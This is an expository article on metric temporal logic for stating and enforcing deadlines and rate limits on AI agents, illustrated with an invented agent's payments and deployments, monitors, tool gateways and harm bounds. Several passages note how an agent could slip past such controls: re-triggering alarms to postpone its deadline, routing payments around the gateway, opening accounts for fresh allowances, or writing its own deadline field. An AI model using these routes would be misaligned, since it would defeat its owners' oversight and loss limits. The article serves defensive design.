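# Metric temporal logic for deadlines and action rate limits

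## Timed traces, time windows and monitors

Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a formal language for stating when events may, must or must not happen. Ordinary temporal logic describes the order of events, such as that an approval comes before a deployment or that a request eventually gets a reply. MTL adds time intervals, so it can require the approval to come at least a day before the deployment and the reply to come within five minutes. Computer scientists developed it to specify real-time systems, in which a correct response that arrives late can count as a failure. Such rules also suit an AI agent, a program built around a language model that acts on someone's behalf by calling other programs, because many of the restrictions an owner would want to place on it concern how often and how soon it acts.

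### An agent's two days

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to deploy software releases and pay suppliers. Managers approve the releases, and the agent does everything else. The table lists every event from a Monday and a Tuesday, timed in minutes from 09:00 on Monday.

| Clock time | Minute | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 60 | approve(A): a manager approves release A |
| Monday 13:48 to 13:59 | 288 to 299 | pay: twelve payments of 400 dollars, one each minute |
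| Monday 14:00 to 14:11 | 300 to 311 | pay: twelve more payments of 400 dollars, one each minute |
| Monday 15:00 | 360 | approve(B): a manager approves release B |
| Tuesday 10:30 | 1530 | deploy(A): the agent deploys release A |
| Tuesday 11:00 | 1560 | deploy(B): the agent deploys release B |

Such a record is a *timed trace*, a sequence of events with timestamps that never decrease. The term in theory papers is "timed word". This trace has 28 events. Two events may share a timestamp, and long stretches may have no events, as happens here between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning.

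Suppose the company checks each action separately and allows a payment if the supplier is on a list and the amount is at most 500 dollars. All 24 payments pass, and 9,600 dollars leave the account in 23 minutes. No limit on single payments could have prevented this. A cap of c dollars per payment limits n payments to n × c dollars, but it doesn't limit n. With a cap of 100 dollars, the agent could still spend 9,600 dollars by making 96 payments. A person who approves each request has much the same problem unless she keeps a tally.

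The deployments have the same problem in another form. By 11:00 on Tuesday someone has approved release B, so a check for an approval succeeds. But if the company wants a full day between approval and deployment, perhaps to give other staff time to object, the deployment is too early, because only twenty hours have passed. To detect this, a check has to compare the times of the two events.

### Order first, then distance

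Temporal logic starts from propositions that are true or false at each event. On the trace, "pay" is true at 24 events and false at the other four. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if, then") have their usual meanings. The temporal operators relate the current event to later or earlier ones.

| Written | Read | True at an event when |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at this event and at every later one |
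| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at this event or at some later one |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at this event or some later one, and φ is true at every event from this one up to just before it |
| H φ | historically φ | φ is true at this event and at every earlier one |
| P φ | once φ | φ is true at this event or at some earlier one |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ is true at this event or some earlier one, and φ is true at every event after it, this one included |

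Some authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. The formula G (deploy(B) → P approve(B)) means that the agent never deploys release B without an approval on record. It is true on the trace, and it would still be true if the manager had approved the release one second before the agent deployed it.

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought this style of reasoning to computer programs. Earlier accounts of correctness applied to programs that take an input, halt and return an output. Pnueli wanted to cover operating systems as well, which are supposed to keep running and answering requests. The paper's two main notions are invariance, a property that holds throughout a run, and eventuality, a guarantee that one situation will at some point follow another. Pnueli also noted that this leaves open whether a system will respond within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but set that question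 aside.

Ron Koymans's metric temporal logic (MTL) of 1990 adds to the time line a distance function that gives how far apart two moments are. In the same year, Alur and Henzinger (1990), in *Real-time Logics*, combined the classical theory of state sequences with a theory of time, using a function that assigns each state a time and never decreases along the sequence. They used this framework to study what different timed logics can express and how hard they are to decide. With Tomás Feder, they also defined MITL, the part of MTL that excludes single-point intervals and therefore constraints such as "exactly ten minutes ago".

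Metric temporal logic makes a small change to the notation, adding time limits as subscripts on temporal operators. *Timed Temporal Logics*, a 2017 survey by Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, gives the example G (problem → F_≤5 repair), which means that a repair follows every problem within five minutes. Without the subscript, the formula would still require a repair but set no deadline for it.

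An interval I on an operator limits how far away in time the other event may be. The subscript ≤60 means 0 to 60 minutes, and ≥1440 means 1,440 minutes (a day) or more. Let w be a trace and τ_i the timestamp at position i, and write (w, i) ⊨ φ for "φ is true at position i of w". The definitions below come from *TEMPORA* (Akshay, Contractor and colleagues, 2025).

- **Once within I.** (w, i) ⊨ P_I φ if there is a position j ≤ i with (w, j) ⊨ φ and τ_i − τ_j ∈ I. In words: φ was true at an event whose distance back from the current one lies in I.
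- **Eventually within I.** (w, i) ⊨ F_I φ if there is a position j ≥ i with (w, j) ⊨ φ and τ_j − τ_i ∈ I. In words: φ will be true at an event whose distance ahead lies in I.
- **Since within I.** (w, i) ⊨ φ S_I ψ if there is a position j ≤ i with (w, j) ⊨ ψ and τ_i − τ_j ∈ I, and (w, k) ⊨ φ for every k with j < k ≤ i. In words: ψ was true at an event at the right distance back, and φ has been true at every event after it.

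The other operators follow from these. U_I is the future counterpart of S_I, H_I φ abbreviates ¬P_I ¬φ, and G_I φ abbreviates ¬F_I ¬φ. P_I φ is itself shorthand for "true S_I φ".

The window includes the current event, so P_≤60 pay is true at any payment, even if there was no earlier one. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict "until" that excludes the current event, so a formula copied from one paper into another can change its meaning. H_I φ is true whenever the window contains no events, because no event in the window contradicts φ. A formula has a truth value only at recorded events, which is called the *pointwise* semantics. A continuous semantics evaluates formulas at every instant and gives different results for some of them.

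If we number the events in the trace from 0, approve(A) is at position 0, the payments are at positions 1 to 24, approve(B) is at 25 and the two deployments are at 26 and 27. The formula P_≥1440 approve(B) is false at position 27, because the time there is 1560 and the only approval of B has timestamp 360, and 1560 − 360 = 1200, which is less than 1440. The agent therefore deployed B too soon. For release A, P_≥1440 approve(A) is true at position 26, because 1530 − 60 = 1470, which exceeds the minimum by 30 minutes.

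The trace has to record which release each approval is for. If it recorded only that somebody had approved something, P_≥1440 approve would also be true at position 27, because the approval of A is 1,500 minutes old by then, and the rule would wrongly allow release B. Two formulas are enough for two releases, but an open-ended supply of releases, users and accounts requires variables, which metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, motivate it with personal data: before a program uses a piece of someone's data, it should have received consent for that piece and that use, so a useful rule has to match the consent to the data.

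For "since", suppose the company lets the agent pay suppliers only if a manager has approved a release in the past four hours and no release has been deployed in the meantime. Then the formula (¬deploy) S_≤240 approve must be true at every payment, where "deploy" and "approve" apply to any release. The formula is true at position 13, minute 300, because the approval at position 0 is exactly 240 minutes back, which is still inside the interval, and none of the positions from 1 to 13 is a deployment. At position 14, one minute later, the distance is 241 and there is no more recent approval, so the formula is false there and at the ten payments that follow. Only the first thirteen of the 24 payments comply, although the payments differ only in their timestamps. If the agent had deployed something at minute 200, the formula would be false at all 24 because the left-hand side of "since" would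 fail.

### Breaches that show in a finite prefix

Whether anyone can catch a breach while the agent is still running depends on the kind of rule. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite executions. A property Q is a *safety property* if every execution outside Q has a finite beginning, or prefix, that no continuation can repair. In symbols, with σ_i for the first i states of an execution σ:

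σ ∉ Q implies that there is an i such that σ_i β ∉ Q for every infinite continuation β.

Less formally, some "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and later events cannot undo it. The early deployment of release B fits this description. The trace contains the breach by minute 1560, and nothing that happens on Wednesday can add an approval of B to Monday morning. A limit of 20 payments in any hour also fits, because the 21st payment within an hour is the bad thing.

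A liveness property is one that every finite prefix can still be extended to satisfy. An example is "The agent eventually deploys every release that a manager approves", since a release that has waited for a year could still be deployed tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "φ until ψ" is the intersection of "φ does not fail before ψ comes" and "ψ comes eventually".

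Adding a measured deadline to a rule can let a monitor detect a violation that it could not otherwise establish. Amara and colleagues explain why no monitor can settle the rule that a grant eventually follows every request. After a grant, a later request may still go unanswered, and after a request, the grant may still arrive, so the monitor can never declare the rule satisfied or broken. If the grant must arrive within 5 time units, the violation is final once five units pass without one. This assumes that time keeps advancing. If infinitely many events could occur before the deadline, at minutes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, the trace would never reach the deadline and no finite prefix would contain the violation. The paper rules out such traces when it turns to monitors, a restriction that excludes no log kept by a real clock.

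### Monitors, enforcers and the gateway

A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a rule has been broken. It needs the events and the formula, but no information about how the monitored system works. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives this as the reason to monitor AI agents. Verifying a system in advance requires a description of its internals, which the owner of an autonomous agent may not have. In the paper's example, an agent is told to pick the cheapest concert ticket. The owner cannot inspect how the agent chooses, but can record each ticket on offer and each ticket the agent bookmarks, and check the two sequences against a formula.

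At any point, a monitor has read only the beginning of a trace, and the rest is unknown. Some monitors report a breach only when it occurs, while an *anticipatory* monitor reports as soon as no continuation could satisfy the rule. In the ticket example, suppose the agent must also finally settle on one particular ticket, priced at 100 euros. Once the agent has bookmarked a cheaper ticket, it cannot return to the 100-euro one without breaking the cheapest-ticket rule, so the anticipatory monitor can immediately report a permanent violation.

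The invented company could use the same foresight. If release B must go live by noon on Tuesday with an approval at least a day old, the approval must exist by noon on Monday. No approval exists at the first payment, at minute 288, so the failure is already certain about 22 hours before the deadline.

A monitor can check some rules without keeping the whole trace. For a rule like P_≥1440 approve(B), it only needs to store the time of the earliest approval. If that approval is too recent, so are all the later ones, as Akshay and colleagues point out for lower bounds in general.

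A monitor does not prevent breaches, though. Given the rule "at most 20 payments in any hour", it reports a breach at minute 308, when the 21st payment has already left the account. *Enforcement* means blocking or causing actions to prevent a breach. An enforcer would have refused the 21st payment and the three after it, and the agent would have spent 8,000 dollars instead of 9,600.

How much an enforcer can guarantee depends on which events it controls. Hublet and colleagues divide events into those an enforcer can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. In their example, the enforcer can keep a door from opening and can close an open one, but it cannot control whether people knock. "Nobody ever knocks" is a safety property, since the first knock violates it permanently, but no enforcer can uphold it. Hublet and colleagues also prove that every enforceable property is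 a safety property.

At the company, an enforcer could suppress payments and deployments but can only observe a manager's approval. Suppose a new rule requires a manager to confirm each deployment within an hour after it happens. The enforcer can't make a manager confirm, so it could uphold the rule only by refusing every deployment. Such an enforcer is *sound*, meaning that the resulting trace always obeys the rule, but it isn't *transparent*, because a transparent enforcer leaves compliant traces unchanged. The rule becomes workable if it is changed to "confirm or roll back within an hour" and the enforcer can trigger the rollback.

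The trace has no events after 11:00 on Tuesday, so a program that runs only when an event arrives would not react when the two deadlines pass at minutes 1590 and 1620. To avoid this problem, Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, build an enforcer that also runs at every clock tick. It keeps a list of pending obligations and their deadlines, removes each obligation when an incoming event fulfils it, and causes the missing event itself when a deadline is about to pass.

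The obvious place to put an enforcer for an AI agent is in front of its tools. The agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to outside programs that do things like send money or ship code. These calls must pass through a *gateway*, a component outside the agent that can refuse them. When a call arrives, the gateway timestamps it, evaluates the rules on the stored history plus the new call, and either forwards the call to the tool or returns a refusal to the agent. In the formal model, a suppressed event is dropped from the trace, so retrying a refused payment does not use up the agent's allowance.

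The gateway keeps its own clock and log, so the limit does not depend on the agent's count of its actions. But the gateway can suppress only the payments that pass through it. If the agent also has a browser and the bank password, or if two agents pay from one account through gateways that share no history, a limit of 20 payments an hour applies to each guarded route but not to the account as a whole. The trace must also record each payment as a separate event. A tool call that runs a script containing thirty payments counts as one event unless those payments also pass through the gateway.

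## How deadlines and rate limits are written as formulas

A gateway can apply a rule only if someone has stated it exactly, but English sentences about time are rarely exact. For example, "Approval must precede deployment by a day" has at least four plausible meanings.

### Four readings of an approval rule

The rule's author may want the approval to be at least a day old, so that other people have time to object, or at most a day old, so that nobody deploys based on a decision made months ago. She may also assume, without writing it down, that a manager can withdraw an approval, or that each approval covers only one deployment. The table gives a formula for each reading, and the formula must be true at every deployment. Times are in minutes, and all events concern the same release.

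| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| At least a day old | P_≥1440 approve |
| At most a day old | P_≤1440 approve |
| At least a day old, not revoked since | (¬revoke) S_≥1440 approve |
| At least a day old, not yet used | (¬deploy) S′_≥1440 approve |

The prime in the last row marks a strict "since". It requires an approval at an earlier event, within the allowed time interval, and no deployment at any event strictly between that approval and now. The ordinary S would also forbid a deployment at the current event, which is itself a deployment, so the formula would be false at every deployment.

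Suppose the agent installs one release on four servers, one after another, while a manager changes her mind twice.

| Minute | Event | At least a day | At most a day | Not revoked | Not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve | | | | |
| 1500 | deploy | true | false | true | true |
| 1600 | deploy | true | false | true | false |
| 1700 | revoke | | | | |
| 1800 | deploy | true | false | false | false |
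| 1900 | approve | | | | |
| 2000 | deploy | true | true | false | false |

No two columns are the same. At minute 2000, the first formula is true because of the approval at minute 0, even though the manager has revoked it, and the second is true because of the approval 100 minutes ago. The third is false because the revocation cancels the old approval and the new one is too recent. Under the third formula, a revocation therefore restarts the waiting period, but a second approval without a revocation does not. If the release may have changed between the two approvals, the company probably wants the latest one to be at least a day old, which is written (¬approve) S_≥1440 approve.

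Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015) give a counterpart to the "not revoked" formula in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*. Their example is a bank rule that a customer who withdraws more than 1,000 dollars must not have been in debt during the last seven days. With timestamps in whole days, they write the no-debt condition as ¬indebt(u) S_[8,∞) outdebt(u), which means that customer u got out of debt at least eight days ago and has not gone back into it. They compare this with CQL, a query language for data streams whose only time construct is a window ending at the present. CQL can therefore express "in the last week" easily but needs workarounds for "at least a week ago".

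The single-use reading is the easiest to get wrong. The same approval must be at least a day old and have come since the last deployment. If the two conditions are checked separately, different approvals can satisfy them. This happens at minute 2000, and the agent would deploy on a 100-minute-old approval. Numbering the approvals avoids this. If each deployment names the approval n that it relies on, the condition becomes P_≥1440 approve(n) ∧ ¬P′ deploy(n), where P′ is "once" restricted to earlier events. Two approvals can then cover two deployments, which the formula in the table doesn't allow because one deployment uses up every approval before it.

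### Stopping within five minutes

The rule "stop within five minutes of an alarm" seems to translate directly into G (alarm → F_≤5 stop). This formula has the general form G (A → F_[a,b] B). *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) illustrates the form with a hospital rule that staff must document an intervention within a set time of a low-oxygen alert.

The formula only requires a "stop" event, but the owner presumably cares whether the agent is still acting. If the alarm comes at minute 0 and the agent logs a stop at minute 3 and pays someone at minute 4, the formula is true. If the agent was already idle and logs nothing, it is false. The formula G (alarm → G_(5,65] ¬pay) instead restricts the actions themselves, forbidding payments for an hour after the five minutes are over. It is true for the idle agent, and also for the agent that paid at minute 4, since that payment fell within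 the five minutes. G (alarm → F_≤5 (stop ∧ G_≤60 ¬pay)) rules out a payment after the stop as well.

Repeated alarms cause another disagreement. With alarms at minutes 0 and 4 and a stop at minute 8, the original formula is false, because each alarm has its own deadline and the agent missed the first. A programmer might instead keep a single timer and restart it at each alarm. That program checks G (alarm → F_(0,5] (stop ∨ alarm)), which is true here. It would also be true if an alarm went off every four minutes and the agent stopped only after the last one, within five minutes. An agent could therefore keep postponing its deadline by triggering the alarm again.

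The formula determines how long a monitor must wait for a verdict. Lanotte defines a *horizon* for this wait, where the horizon of F_[a,b] φ is b plus the horizon of φ. The horizon is five minutes for the original stopping rule and 65 minutes for the version with an hour of inactivity. A monitor for the second version may therefore need 65 minutes to confirm that the agent complied, although it can often report a failure sooner.

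When a deadline rule has variables, its formula must also specify who has to meet the deadline. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas. One of its example rules requires a manager to approve any published report within six days. The formula is publish(r) → F_[0,6] ∃m. approve(m, r), where ∃m means that some manager approves. Without ∃m, the formula leaves the manager m unspecified. MonPoly rejects that version because it reports each violation by listing the values that caused it, and for an unapproved report every possible value of m would qualify.

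### Counting events in an hour

The simplest rate limit is one payment in any hour:

G (pay → ¬P′_<60 pay)

The formula describes a cool-down in which the agent has to wait at least 60 minutes after one payment before making the next. The subscript is <60 rather than ≤60, so two payments exactly an hour apart are allowed. Such details are easy to lose. In the MonPoly paper, Basin and colleagues print a 30-day rule with the interval [0,30) but give the tool an input file with [0,30], which is a day longer when timestamps are whole days.

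For two payments in any hour, it is natural to nest the same operator and forbid a payment that follows a payment within an hour, which in turn follows another within an hour:

G ¬(pay ∧ P′_<60 (pay ∧ P′_<60 pay))

This doesn't work because the nested one-hour windows add up. Payments at minutes 0, 50 and 100 violate the formula although no hour contains more than two of them. The error grows with the limit. Nested twenty times, the formula would forbid 21 payments spaced 59 minutes apart, which take 19 hours and 40 minutes. Halving the inner windows to 30 minutes makes the formula miss real violations. Payments at minutes 0, 40 and 50 all fall within an hour, but the formula allows them because the 40-minute gap is longer than the window.

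If timestamps are whole minutes, a formula can list every case, though this is clumsy. For each d from 0 to 59, it needs a case in which the previous payment was exactly d minutes ago and another came less than 60 − d minutes before that one. A limit of two therefore takes 60 cases, and each increase in the limit adds another level of nesting. In dense time the list would be infinite, and theorems about counting show when some other formula can replace it.

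The practical solution is to add a counting operator. Let Cⁿ_I φ mean that φ is true at n or more events whose distance back from now is in I. Then "at most k payments in any hour" is written G ¬Cᵏ⁺¹_<60 pay. The invented company's agent breaks this limit, with k = 20, at minute 308.

### Adding up amounts per user

A count treats a payment of 5 dollars and one of 500 alike. To cap the money itself, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues extended MFOTL with aggregation operators modelled on those of the database language SQL. Their leading example is a rule against fraud, that no user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars from a credit card account within 31 days:

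G ∀u. ∀s. [SUM_a a. P_[0,31) withdraw(u, a)](s; u) → s ≤ 10000

The part inside the brackets after the dot collects every pair of a user u and an amount a where u withdrew a in the last 31 days. The operator SUM_a adds up the amounts separately for each user, and (s; u) means that s is the total for user u. The rest of the formula requires every s to be at most 10,000.

The same paper points out a flaw in this short form of the formula. The logic works with sets, and a set contains each pair only once. If Bob withdraws 9 and 3 dollars on day 5 and another 3 on day 8, the sum on day 8 is 12 instead of 15, because the two withdrawals of 3 dollars merge. Likewise, the 24 payments of 400 dollars in the company's trace would add up to only 400 dollars. An agent could therefore take any amount out of an account in equal instalments without breaking the rule.

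To keep a sum from merging equal withdrawals, the formula can attach something that makes each event distinct. Basin and colleagues add a predicate ts(τ), which holds of the current timestamp τ, and sum over withdraw(u, a) ∧ ts(τ). This still merges equal withdrawals with the same timestamp, so the MonPoly version uses tp(i), where i is the event's position in the log. SQL avoids the problem by keeping duplicates, but this is hard to do in a logic. A result that satisfies both φ and ψ could count once or twice in "φ or ψ", and some standard logical laws fail depending on the choice, while negation is even harder to handle.

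The MonPoly paper applies its 30-day version of the rule to a small log. Alice withdraws 6,000 dollars on day 10 and again on day 30, and the tool reports a violation with a total of 12,000. Charlie withdraws 2,000 on day 20 and 9,000 on day 60. His total is 11,000, but the withdrawals are 40 days apart, so there is no violation.

The variables after the semicolon determine whom a limit covers. If the formula groups withdrawals by user, ten agents with separate accounts may withdraw 100,000 dollars between them, and an agent that can open accounts gets a new allowance with each one. Without the grouping variable, the formula caps the combined total for all users. The threshold can also vary, as in another of the 2015 paper's rules, where each user sets a limit ℓ and the subformula (¬∃ℓ′. limit(u, ℓ′)) S limit(u, ℓ) finds the most recent one. For an agent, this is safe only if someone else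 controls the "limit" events.

### Sliding windows, fixed windows and token buckets

Many services state limits like "100 requests per minute" without specifying which minutes the limit covers. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a common format for web servers to announce a quota and a time window, but expressly leaves the choice of rate-limiting algorithm open. Three algorithms are common, and they allow different numbers of events.

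A *sliding window* limiter applies the counting formula directly. It stores the time of each event it has allowed, discards times older than the window, and rejects a new event if k times remain.

A *fixed window* needs only one counter, which restarts at each boundary, such as the start of a clock hour. As a formula, this is a count grouped by hour. If each payment carries the number h of its clock hour, the rule is

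G ∀h. ∀n. [CNT_i i. P (pay(h) ∧ tp(i))](n; h) → n ≤ 20

where CNT counts instead of adding. The company's agent never breaks this rule, since it makes twelve payments before 14:00 and twelve after. In the worst case the agent makes k payments just before the boundary and k just after. It can't do better than that within one hour, because any stretch of 60 minutes touches at most two clock hours. The maximum is therefore 2k.

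A *token bucket* holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each event removes one token, but must wait or fail if the bucket holds less than one. The networking textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* works through a bucket of capacity 4 that gains a third of a token per millisecond. If a packet arrives every millisecond from time 0, the first five pass, and the sixth fails because the bucket holds only two thirds of a token.

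At the start of any period of length T, the bucket contains at most b tokens, and it gains at most rT during the period. Each event uses one token, so at most b + rT events can pass. Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* gives the same bound for network traffic and adds a second bucket for the peak rate, so the smaller of the two bounds applies.

A bucket with capacity k and refill rate k/W does not enforce "k per window W", because it can allow k + (k/W) × W = 2k over one window. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026) encountered this difference in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits*, where they scheduled calls to language models whose providers cap text tokens per minute. They planned with sliding windows, while Anthropic documents a continuously refilled bucket. They proved that the bucket never refuses a schedule that respects the sliding limit. The converse fails, because a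 full bucket can pass up to twice the limit within 60 seconds. The proof therefore helps a client that wants to avoid refusals, but an owner can't rely on such a bucket to hold an agent to the sliding limit.

To guarantee at most k events within W, the bucket must satisfy b + rW ≤ k. If events are counted in whole numbers and the window excludes its far end, the weaker condition b + rW ≤ k + 1 is enough, because the token for event k + 1 arrives no sooner than W after the first event, when the window has closed. Setting b = 1 and r = 1/W gives the one-payment cool-down. The guarantee reduces throughput, since a bucket that allows a large initial burst must refill slowly.

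The table applies the bounds to a nominal limit of 20 payments an hour. Each period includes its start and excludes its end.

| Limiter | Most in any 10 minutes | Most in any hour | Most in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 20 per 60 minutes | 20 | 20 | 480 |
| Fixed window, 20 per clock hour | 40 | 40 | 500 |
| Bucket of 20, one token every 3 minutes | 23 | 39 | 499 |
| Bucket of 11, one token every 6 minutes | 12 | 20 | 250 |

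Over a day the first three hardly differ. Over an hour, the choice can double what an agent gets through.

Engineers usually justify the looser algorithms by their lower memory use. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) calculates that a million users, each limited to 100 requests, need 16 megabytes for fixed windows or token buckets and 800 megabytes for sliding windows, which store an eight-byte timestamp per request. That difference matters to a large website, but one agent with a limit of 20 needs only 160 bytes for its timestamps, so memory is no reason to accept the looser bound.

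Guan also combines the sliding count with a minimum gap between requests. A gap of one minute would spread 20 payments over at least 19 minutes, so someone might notice the payments before the last one is made.

### How much harm fits under a limit

The sliding limit also bounds the number of events in a period of any length T. The period can be divided into ⌈T/W⌉ pieces (T/W rounded up), each of length W except possibly a shorter last one. Each piece contains at most k events, so at most k × ⌈T/W⌉ events can happen in time T. An agent can reach this maximum by making k payments at once at the start of each piece.

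Now let T be the time from an agent's first harmful action until people have noticed and stopped it, and suppose that no action does more than h of harm. Then the total harm is at most

h × k × ⌈T/W⌉

If an agent can make at most 20 payments an hour of at most 500 dollars each, and someone responds after three and a half hours, rounded up to four, the agent can pay out at most 500 × 20 × 4 = 40,000 dollars. If the agent goes wrong at 18:00 on Friday and nobody checks until 09:00 on Monday, the response time T is 63 hours and the same limits allow up to 630,000 dollars.

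Adding a second limit with a longer window reduces the possible loss more than tightening the hourly limit. With "at most 60 payments in any 24 hours", the bound on the weekend loss falls to 500 × 60 × 3 = 90,000 dollars. If the window W is at least as long as the slowest plausible response time T, the last factor is 1 and the bound is h × k, the largest payment times the number allowed per window. A limit of 100 payments a week would then keep the loss to 50,000 dollars. The owner can also start from the loss she could bear and work backwards to the limit. If she caps the total paid per window at M instead of the number of payments, the loss is at most M × ⌈T/W⌉, regardless of h.

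Two of the assumptions need checking in practice. The first is that the limiter's count is correct. Guan checks and updates the count in one indivisible step, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both be allowed when only one more is within the limit. But when parts of the system lose contact, Guan prioritises availability over keeping every copy of the count consistent. That is reasonable for web traffic, whereas a gateway that guards a bank account should probably refuse payments until it can read the count. The second assumption is that the limit covers everything that can do harm. If ten agents each have their own limit, the bound on their combined actions is ten times as high.

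The largest assumption is the cap h. If one action can empty the account, delete the only backup or publish a password, then neither h nor the product is a useful bound. Any limit above zero allows the whole loss, and a limit of zero is a ban. Harm that continues after the action causes a similar problem. A single faulty release that loses 100 dollars a minute until someone removes it costs 378,000 dollars over the 63-hour weekend. Rate limits are therefore close to useless against single catastrophic actions, and suit actions that each do little harm.

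For those, a minimum delay is better because it lets people intervene before the harm. The day between approval and deployment prevents the loss entirely if somebody uses it to review the release. But if a manager approves a release at 17:00 on Friday, it becomes eligible for deployment at 17:00 on Saturday, when the people who might object are at home.

### Deadlines that depend on data

The company might therefore require one *working* day between approval and deployment. The wait is then 24 hours after a Tuesday approval and 72 hours after a Friday one, and no single subscript on P covers both. Interval bounds in MTL and MFOTL are constants. A formula can compare amounts with a limit that a user has set, but it can't take the length of a window from an event.

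Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, ran into the same restriction in an experiment with simulated traffic and real security hardware. An emergency vehicle approaches a junction and requests a green light from the roadside computer. The computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, so the time allowed is D = d/v, the vehicle's distance divided by its speed at the moment of the request. From 100 metres away, that is 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and about 3.3 seconds at 110 km/h. The natural way to write this deadline is G (request → F_≤D decision), but D is different for each request, so this isn't a formula of MFOTL.

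As a workaround, Nikou and colleagues calculated the deadline outside the logic. When a request came in at time t_r, the recording software stored the absolute deadline, t_r + D, in the event. Checking the decision time against it then took only ordinary arithmetic. Nikou and colleagues did not run a temporal-logic monitor on the result because they thought this would test the encoding and not the underlying rule.

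Comparing the two times when a decision arrives doesn't detect a decision that never arrives. A formula that covers both cases, with e for the stored deadline of request q and ts(t) for the current time, is

G ∀q. ∀e. ∀t. ((¬decision(q)) S′ request(q, e)) ∧ ts(t) → t ≤ e

While a request has no earlier decision, the current time must not be past its deadline. A late decision violates the formula when it arrives. If no decision arrives, the first event of any kind after the deadline violates the formula, even if that event is a clock tick.

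The working-day rule can be written the same way. The software that records an approval looks up the calendar and stores the earliest permitted deployment time e in the event approve(x, e). Each deployment of x must then be preceded by an approval of x whose e is no later than the time of deployment.

This makes the monitor depend on the software that fills in the deadline. If that software misreads the calendar or the vehicle's speed, the monitor will check the wrong deadline without any sign of a fault, and an agent that could write the field itself could choose its own deadline. Constant bounds also let a monitor discard events that are too old to matter. With deadlines in the data, the monitor needs another way to determine when it can discard a request.

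The vehicle study also shows how one time limit can hide violations of another. The roadside computer must prove that nobody has tampered with its software, and it renews that proof only every few seconds. A green light therefore requires a decision within D and a proof no older than F at the time of the decision. The system's reasons for refusal include "stale" for an old proof and "late" for a slow decision, and it checks for staleness first. Because the proof dates from before the request, its age at the decision is at least the time the decision took. If F is no larger than D, every late decision therefore also has a stale proof, and the system never reports "late". An operator reading the log would conclude that the proofs were too old even if the real problem was slow decisions.

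In the experiment, which set F equal to D, the age of the proof affected how early a vehicle had to make its request far more than the speed of the decision did. About 95 percent of decisions took less than 0.56 seconds, so a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h with a new proof would have to make its request at least 17 metres before the junction. If proofs are renewed every two seconds and the request arrives just before a renewal, the distance rises to 78 metres. If they are renewed every ten seconds, the longest interval the system tolerates, it rises to 323 metres.

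## Proofs about dense and discrete time

The examples so far give times in whole minutes and use pointwise semantics, which evaluates formulas only at recorded events. These are two separate choices, and papers on timed logic combine them differently. Timestamps are whole numbers of ticks in *discrete time* and real or rational numbers in *dense time*, where there is always another moment between any two. In *continuous semantics*, the alternative to pointwise semantics, a formula also has a truth value at instants when nothing happens.

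### A formula that changes its truth value

*On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019) links the choice of semantics to what the propositions describe. Pointwise semantics suits events, such as "the agent pays". "The account is frozen" describes a lasting condition, so it makes sense to ask whether it holds at any given instant. In continuous semantics, a trace is a function from instants to states, and a payment becomes a state that lasts for a single instant.

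The following formula is true in one semantics and false in the other:

P_=1440 P_≤60 approve(A)

The formula means that exactly a day ago, someone had approved release A within the preceding hour. In the invented company's trace, the agent deploys release A at minute 1530, a day after minute 90. The approval came at minute 60, half an hour before minute 90, so the formula is true at the deployment in continuous semantics. In pointwise semantics it is false, because the outer operator needs an event at minute 90 and the trace has none. If the gateway logged a clock tick at minute 90, the formula would become true in pointwise semantics too, although a tick has nothing to do with approvals. Without the tick, the formula stays false in pointwise semantics even if the outer interval is widened to between 1,440 and 1,450 minutes, since the trace has no events between minutes 80 and 90.

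Most of the rules in the previous section avoid this problem because their inner formulas refer to an event, such as a stop or an approval. An exception is the rule that compares the current time with a stored deadline. In continuous semantics, this rule becomes false as soon as the deadline passes without a decision, rather than at the next event.

### Consistent rules and obedient models

The best-known theorems about MTL answer two questions. The first is *satisfiability*, which is whether any trace makes a formula true. An owner who has written thirty rules could use it to check whether they contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires a deployment within a day of every approval, and another forbids deployment for two days after an approval. A trace without approvals satisfies both rules, so the check reveals the contradiction only if the owner adds the condition that somebody approves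 a release.

*Model checking* determines whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a formula. The model is usually a *timed automaton*, a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at the same speed. Each transition can test the clocks and reset some of them.

A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always ends with the right answer. Whether satisfiability is decidable depends on both choices described above and on whether traces are finite or infinite. In the theorems below, MTL has only future operators unless stated otherwise.

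### How "exactly one unit later" stores a computation

The difficulty comes from formulas of the form G (p → F_=1 q), which require q to hold exactly one time unit after every p. Such a formula can serve as memory. A queue machine has finitely many control states and one queue, and at each step it either writes a message to the back of the queue or reads the one at the front. If it makes no errors, it can compute anything a Turing machine can, because it can keep the tape in the queue and cycle through it once for each step of the Turing machine.

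Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, record a run of such a machine as a timed trace. For every message m, they require

G (write(m) → F_=1 read(m))

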